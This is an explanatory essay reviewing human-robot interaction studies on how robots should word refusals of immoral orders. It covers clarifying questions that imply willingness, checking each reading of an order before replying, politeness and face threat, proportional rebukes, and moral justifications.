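Many robots that understand speech ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before they check whether the order is acceptable. If someone tells such a robot to punch Sean and it knows two people called Sean, it asks which one. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, argue that this question implies a willingness to punch at least one of them. Even if the robot then refuses to punch one Sean, it has not ruled out punching the other.

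When a robot asks which of two versions of an order a person meant, listeners assume it is open to at least one of them, as Jackson and Williams point out in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*. The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation helps explain why. According to Grice, people expect one another's remarks to be relevant and to ask for no more information than the conversation needs, so they don't expect the question from a robot that would refuse both versions and has no use for the answer.

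In 2019, they tested the effect of such questions on 58 people online. Everyone first watched a video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, said that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on a laboratory computer. Participants then rated, from 1 (impermissible) to 7 (permissible), how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers and how permissible the robot would believe it was. Next, half of them saw a person ask the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other half saw a person ask it to knock the computer over. In both videos, the robot asked whether to do this to the one on the left or the one on the right. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

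At first, participants firmly considered it impermissible to knock over a computer; their average rating was probably between 1.8 and 2.6. After the exchange about knocking one over, they considered it more permissible and thought the robot would too. On both questions, the change was about one standard deviation larger than in the group that saw the request to inspect, a large effect. The data were more than 300 times as likely if the exchange made a difference as if it made none (the Bayes factors were 331 for the robot's supposed belief and 310 for participants' own judgement).

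The experiment does not establish that the robot's question caused the change, because the two groups also heard different requests. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that hearing a person ask for the computer to be knocked over could have caused the change by itself. They also wonder whether participants inferred that the computers were unimportant. In that case, participants changed their minds about the computers' importance, not about whether it is wrong to damage valuable equipment.

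### Checking each reading before asking

Jackson and Williams then wrote an algorithm that checks whether each possible reading of an order is acceptable before the robot replies. It works as follows:

1. List the possible readings of the order.
2. For each reading, make a temporary copy of the robot's model of the world and simulate carrying out the order in it.
3. Keep the readings that the robot can carry out without a forbidden action or result. Record why each of the others fails.
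4. If several readings remain, ask the person to choose among those only. If one remains, say that this is the assumed meaning and start work. If none remains, explain why each reading is ruled out.

In a demonstration, a simulated robot could see two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. It had rules against destroying anything and against fetching the fragile vase.

| Order | Acceptable readings | The robot's response |
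|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook | Both notebooks | Asks which one |
| Get the vase | The plastic vase | Says it assumes the plastic one is meant, explains that it cannot get the other, and fetches it |
| Destroy the notebook | None | Says it cannot destroy either, because destroying things is forbidden |

They tested the algorithm's output on 80 people, who watched a video in which a man alone in the office decides that he deserves a bonus and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. Half the participants heard the robot ask whether he meant the green box or the red one. The others heard it say that it could not steal either box because stealing is forbidden. Those who heard the refusal considered the robot more intelligent and its reply more appropriate. They were also less inclined to think that the robot would approve of the theft (Bayes factor 12,924) or that the theft would be permissible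 (Bayes factor 18.7).

The man made the same request in both videos, so the request alone cannot explain these differences. But nobody rated the theft before watching, so the question may have made stealing seem more acceptable, or the refusal may have made it seem less so. The evidence that "which one?" misleads people about the robot is therefore stronger than the evidence that it weakens their own norms.

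With two bags in the hall, the algorithm would make the robot say that it assumes the man means his own bag, and look in that one. If he meant the visitor's, he would have to say so. Jackson and Williams recognise that assuming the innocent interpretation can be a mistake, especially when it is the only acceptable one among dozens. They suggest that the robot wait for confirmation when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. An order as vague as "take the thing to the place" may also have thousands of interpretations, too many to simulate or list.

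The algorithm also requires the robot to identify which readings of the command are forbidden. A robot that is only 70% sure whose bag it is looking at has to ask before it can do that. It could include the condition in its question: "Is that your bag? If it's your visitor's, I'd have to ask her first." The experiments did not test this wording, but it should avoid the false impression because the man learns that one of the two answers will lead to a refusal.

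### Why refusals can offend

If the bag is the visitor's, the robot has to refuse without needlessly humiliating the man. Researchers usually analyse this problem with the politeness theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1987. Its central concept is face, the public self-image that people want to protect. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of one's character and desires, and negative face is the wish to act freely, without being imposed on. A face threat is a remark that damages either.

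An order threatens the negative face of the person who receives it. A refusal mainly threatens the positive face of the person who gave the order, especially if the reason is moral, because it implies that he should not have wanted what he asked for. The threat also depends on how much power each person has, how well they know each other and how much is being asked.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the refusals of language models, adds that a refusal can threaten negative face by interfering with what the person planned to do. The wording affects which kind of face is threatened. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, while suggestions and offers impose on negative face. If the robot says "you shouldn't go through her things", it threatens the man's image of himself as a decent host. If it says "shall I ask her to come in?", it avoids criticising him but steers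 him towards a conversation he may have wanted to avoid.

### A game hint and a wallet

Jackson and colleagues predicted that the face threat in a refusal should be proportional to the severity of the violation. In their 2019 experiment, a separate group of 58 people watched the robot Pepper teach two students the board game Battleship. One student left to take a phone call. In one version, the other student then asked Pepper for a hint about how to win, and in the second version he asked it to check the absent student's wallet for money.

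The robot gives one of two replies. The mild one is a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" The harsh one is a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations and rated the robot after each. They rated its harshness from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning exactly right.

| Request | Mild question | Rebuke |
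|---|---|---|
| Game hint | About right | Much too harsh, and people liked the robot less |
| Look in the wallet | Perhaps not harsh enough, but no clear loss of liking | About right |

The evidence in the table varies greatly in strength. The Bayes factor was nearly 89,000 for the rebuke being too harsh for the hint request, 96 for the drop in liking, and only 2.7 for the mild reply to the wallet request being too soft. Jackson repeated the comparison with 118 people and a different robot, and this time participants clearly thought the mild reply to the wallet request was not harsh enough. They again judged the rebuke too harsh for the hint request.

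Jackson and colleagues advise designers who are unsure to choose the milder reply, since it did not make people like the robot less. This is good advice for keeping the robot popular, but a visitor who overheard the robot answer a command about her wallet with a gentle "are you sure?" might reasonably want a firmer reply. The participants in the second experiment would have agreed with her.

There is less reason to think a harsher refusal does more to uphold the norm. In the 2019 experiment, the choice of reply had no meaningful effect on how permissible participants considered the request. Jackson and colleagues suggest this is because neither reply implied that the robot might comply. Unlike "which one?", the question "are you sure?" expresses disapproval.

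The experiment used one minor request, for a hint that would spoil a game, and one serious request, to look in a wallet, which would invade someone's privacy. People might judge a rebuke differently for a minor invasion of privacy, such as reading the label on a visitor's bag.

### When other people are listening

A refusal can embarrass the man more if his friends hear it, but it may also teach them something. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, wrote a simple formula for this trade-off:

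U = Σ(|Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S꜀|) − Σ(Iᵢ × F)

U is the value of a reply. Sₐ is how severe the violation really is, Sᵢ is how severe listener *i* thinks it is, and S꜀ is the severity that the reply conveys. The first sum is therefore largest when the reply corrects listeners who misjudged the severity. F is the reply's threat to the face of the person who gave the order, and Iᵢ is how much that person cares about looking good in front of listener *i*. The listeners in both sums include the person who gave the order.

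Suppose the search has a severity of 7, but the man thinks it is only 3. A mild question conveys a severity of 5 and has a face threat of 1, while a rebuke conveys 7 and has a face threat of 3. If he is alone and face threat is weighted by I = 0.5, the question reduces his error from 4 to 2 and is worth (4 − 2) − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The rebuke reduces his error to 0 and is worth (4 − 0) − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so the robot should rebuke him.

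If the man is with a friend who also thinks the severity is 3 and whose good opinion matters a great deal to him (I = 2), the question is worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and the rebuke only 8 − 7.5 = 0.5. The robot should ask the mild question, even though the rebuke would correct two people instead of one.

Wen and Williams call the model naive and mainly use it to show what is missing. The formula adds the same amount for every listener, though losing face in front of 112 people is hardly worse than in front of 102. It also treats the victim like any bystander, though a visitor in that position might be grateful to hear the robot defend her or might prefer to speak for herself. Some shame may also do the offender good, as a Confucian argument for moral rebukes holds, but a robot that gave this benefit too much weight might look for chances to shame people in public.

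The formula also subtracts embarrassment from moral instruction as if both had the same unit, which is even harder to justify than adding severity scores. Wen and Williams worry that robots that call out violations could be used for surveillance. This is a reason to limit the man's robot to explaining its own refusals rather than commenting on everything its owner does wrong.

### Direct and indirect politeness

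People can soften a refusal in several ways, and not all of them suit a robot. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, compared four strategies from Brown and Levinson's theory. For the bag, they might sound like this:

| Strategy | How it works | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | States the point plainly | "I won't look in her bag. That would be wrong." |
| Negative politeness | Uses formal language, apologies and rules | "I'm sorry, but guests' bags are private, so I can't look." |
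| Positive politeness | Uses informal language and appeals to belonging | "Come on, my friend, we don't do that to our guests." |
| Off record | Hints at the criticism | "Some people like to keep their things to themselves." |

An earlier study by Mott and other colleagues had 31 students at an engineering university work through a scenario with a robot in the room. The new study showed videos of the same scenario to 200 people online. While a teammate is away, someone asks the robot to tamper with payment codes, cheat on a task, join in bullying or play a prank. Each participant saw the robot reply once to each request, using a different strategy each time.

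Both studies supported what Mott and colleagues call bounded proportionality. The robot should match its firmness to the severity of the violation, but use only the first two strategies, which are direct. People in the online study described indirect replies as uncanny, irritating, or at odds with the norms of working together. A robot that calls the man "my friend" while correcting him may seem to be faking a friendship, whereas few people object to a machine that cites a rule.

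This finding complicates the advice to choose the milder reply, because the mild reply in the Battleship experiments was itself indirect. A robot can be both gentle and direct by using negative politeness. If it says "I'm sorry, but guests' bags are private," it plainly refuses to search the bag without commenting on the man's character. None of these studies compared that sort of reply with "are you sure?" for the same request, so this suggestion is an inference from two sets of results.

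### Which reasons to give

An order can be both wrong and beyond the robot's ability. If a robot is told to open a visitor's bag and the clasp is too stiff for its gripper, its reply could mention the clasp, her privacy or both. Mentioning only the clasp suggests that the robot would open the bag if it could, while mentioning only her privacy may suggest that it is able to.

In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied which reasons people prefer. In their videos, a small Nao robot stands between two people, one of them asleep. The person who is awake tells the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which makes nine requests that vary in how wrong they are and how hard they would be for the robot.

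Each of the 97 participants saw three requests. After each request, they watched four possible refusals and chose the one they preferred, for a total of 291 choices.

| Reason in the refusal | Empty cup | Water | Hot coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 42 | 42 | 48 | 132 |
| Moral reason and inability | 42 | 42 | 42 | 126 |
| Inability only | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| No reason | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

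The preferred refusal included a moral reason in 89% of cases. The severity and difficulty of the request made almost no difference to this preference. For each, the data were more than 7,000 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. That figure probably overstates the evidence somewhat, since every participant contributed three choices, but the pattern is clear from the table.

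This result is consistent with the Battleship experiments, where severity mattered a great deal, if severity affects how strongly a robot should express its moral reason but not whether it should give one. Hanson and colleagues had already matched the robot's wording to the request. The robot called throwing an empty cup "kind of wrong" and throwing hot coffee "really wrong". Participants chose which reasons to include, but they could not choose a harsh reply to a minor request.

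Hanson and colleagues also did not test a request as innocent as asking for a game hint. Even the requests with an empty cup averaged 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness. People might see no need for a moral reason if the man asked the robot to mow the lawn a little too early.

Participants disagreed about whether the robot should say it was unable to carry out the command. Some thought this weakened the moral point. One wrote that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted to know what the robot could do, or hoped a practical obstacle would discourage the person from asking again. The researchers had already told participants what the robot could do, so this information was less useful to them than it would be to a new owner.

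The moral reason can cite a rule or a role. The robot might say that looking in a guest's bag would violate her privacy, or that a good carer would not do it. Hanson and colleagues describe studies by Ruchen Wen and others that compared such reasons and found that people's preferences depended on the context. This agrees with the later test of GPT-4, in which people varied their reasons while the model nearly always mentioned the role. A role-based reason has the advantage of explaining why the robot still tries to help, which matters if good conduct means filling a role well. But it is less convincing when people disagree about the role, and the man may believe that a good carer does what her client asks.

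### Justifying a choice

The robot could truthfully tell the man, "I didn't open it because my privacy rule outranked your order," but this only explains what happened inside the robot. "I didn't open it because she trusted us to leave it alone" gives him a justification, since it appeals to something he may also value. Malle and Phillips tested this difference in 2023 with robots in moral dilemmas, where both acting and not acting could violate a norm. According to Hanson and colleagues, justifications that cited norms preserved trust and reduced blame, but correct causal explanations did not.

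*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular act while respecting its general ability to make decisions. So the man might stay annoyed about the bag but still trust the robot with his medicine.

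If persuasive justifications restore trust among people who disagree with a decision, they may also do so when the decision was bad. A robot should therefore cite only the norms that actually determined its choice. If the man overrides its refusal and it has to tell the visitor about the search, it can explain that he ordered it to open her bag, but it cannot honestly justify a search it judged to be wrong. It could honestly justify the search if it had opened the bag to get an inhaler because he was struggling to breathe.

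Trust may also depend on how much people are involved in a decision. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) concludes that robots should balance automation with user involvement when managing conflicts, so that people trust them more. The man may therefore want some say in what happens next, as well as a reason.

The robot can give him that by offering an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai give the example of a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. In an empathic refusal, the robot says it is worried that somebody could get hurt, while in a constructive one it says that it cannot lift the crate safely but can fetch a dolly. For the bag, a constructive reply would be "I'm sorry, but that's your visitor's bag, and it's private. Is there something you need? I can ask her." The question does not suggest that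 the robot might search the bag, and it gives the man a chance to mention the missing glasses or any other concern.

### The robot's voice and the listener's gender

Pepper has a narrow waist and a lower body shaped like a skirt, so participants in the first Battleship experiment may have thought of it as female. When Jackson repeated the experiment with 118 people, he used a Nao robot, which looks less gendered. He named it Bob or Alice and gave it a matching voice. He also varied whether a man or a woman made the request.

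Men tended to like Bob more after he rebuked someone, and Alice less when she did. Women tended to prefer the robot when it had the same gender as the person it was refusing. Participants also found the robot too polite when it refused a man. These patterns are hard to rely on because likeability depended on a combination of all five factors in the experiment, and the eight combinations of genders had only about 15 participants each. The overall patterns for Bob and Alice and for matching genders were statistically significant, but the comparisons between individual pairs of conditions were not.

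Even if these differences are reliable, they would show only that people penalise a robot with a female voice for refusing, which doesn't mean it should be meeker. The penalty may reflect a prejudice that designers should not accommodate, and other research suggests they don't need to. Jackson describes a Swedish study by Katie Winkle and colleagues of children aged 4 to 15, in which a female-presenting robot answered sexist abuse. When it argued back with reasons or counterattacked, girls found it more credible and boys' opinion of it did not change. Follow-up work with adults in the United States, Sweden and Japan also found that breaking certain gender norms made a robot more credible. Researchers don't agree on the best reply, however, and a Korean study recommended that conversational agents answer abuse with empathy and apologies.

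### Watching a refusal and receiving one

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who watched short videos online, and most of them were American. Jackson and Williams used videos in their cash-box experiment because they could not ethically make participants ask a robot for something the participants thought immoral. But with videos, the people who rated the refusals were not the people whose face the robot threatened. An onlooker may like a robot's rebuke of a would-be thief more than the thief would. In Jackson's repeat of the Battleship experiment, the person in the video did not react to the robot's reply.

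The medium may matter less. Jackson and Williams got similar results when people read about a clarifying question and when they watched one, and Mott and colleagues' online results matched those from students who were in the room with the robot. However, all of these studies recorded what people said about a robot, and none shows whether they would behave differently afterwards. A single session also cannot show how someone feels after a robot has refused them several times in a week.

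The relationship between the robot and the person it refuses may limit the results most. Participants in the first Battleship experiment saw the student and the robot as near-equals, with the student having slightly more authority. The man is the robot's client, in his own home, and may depend on it to get through the day. According to politeness theory, the difference in power affects how threatening a remark is, so a rebuke that seemed about right between near-equals could be too harsh for him. He might then stop asking the robot for things he needs, and likeability ratings would not show this.
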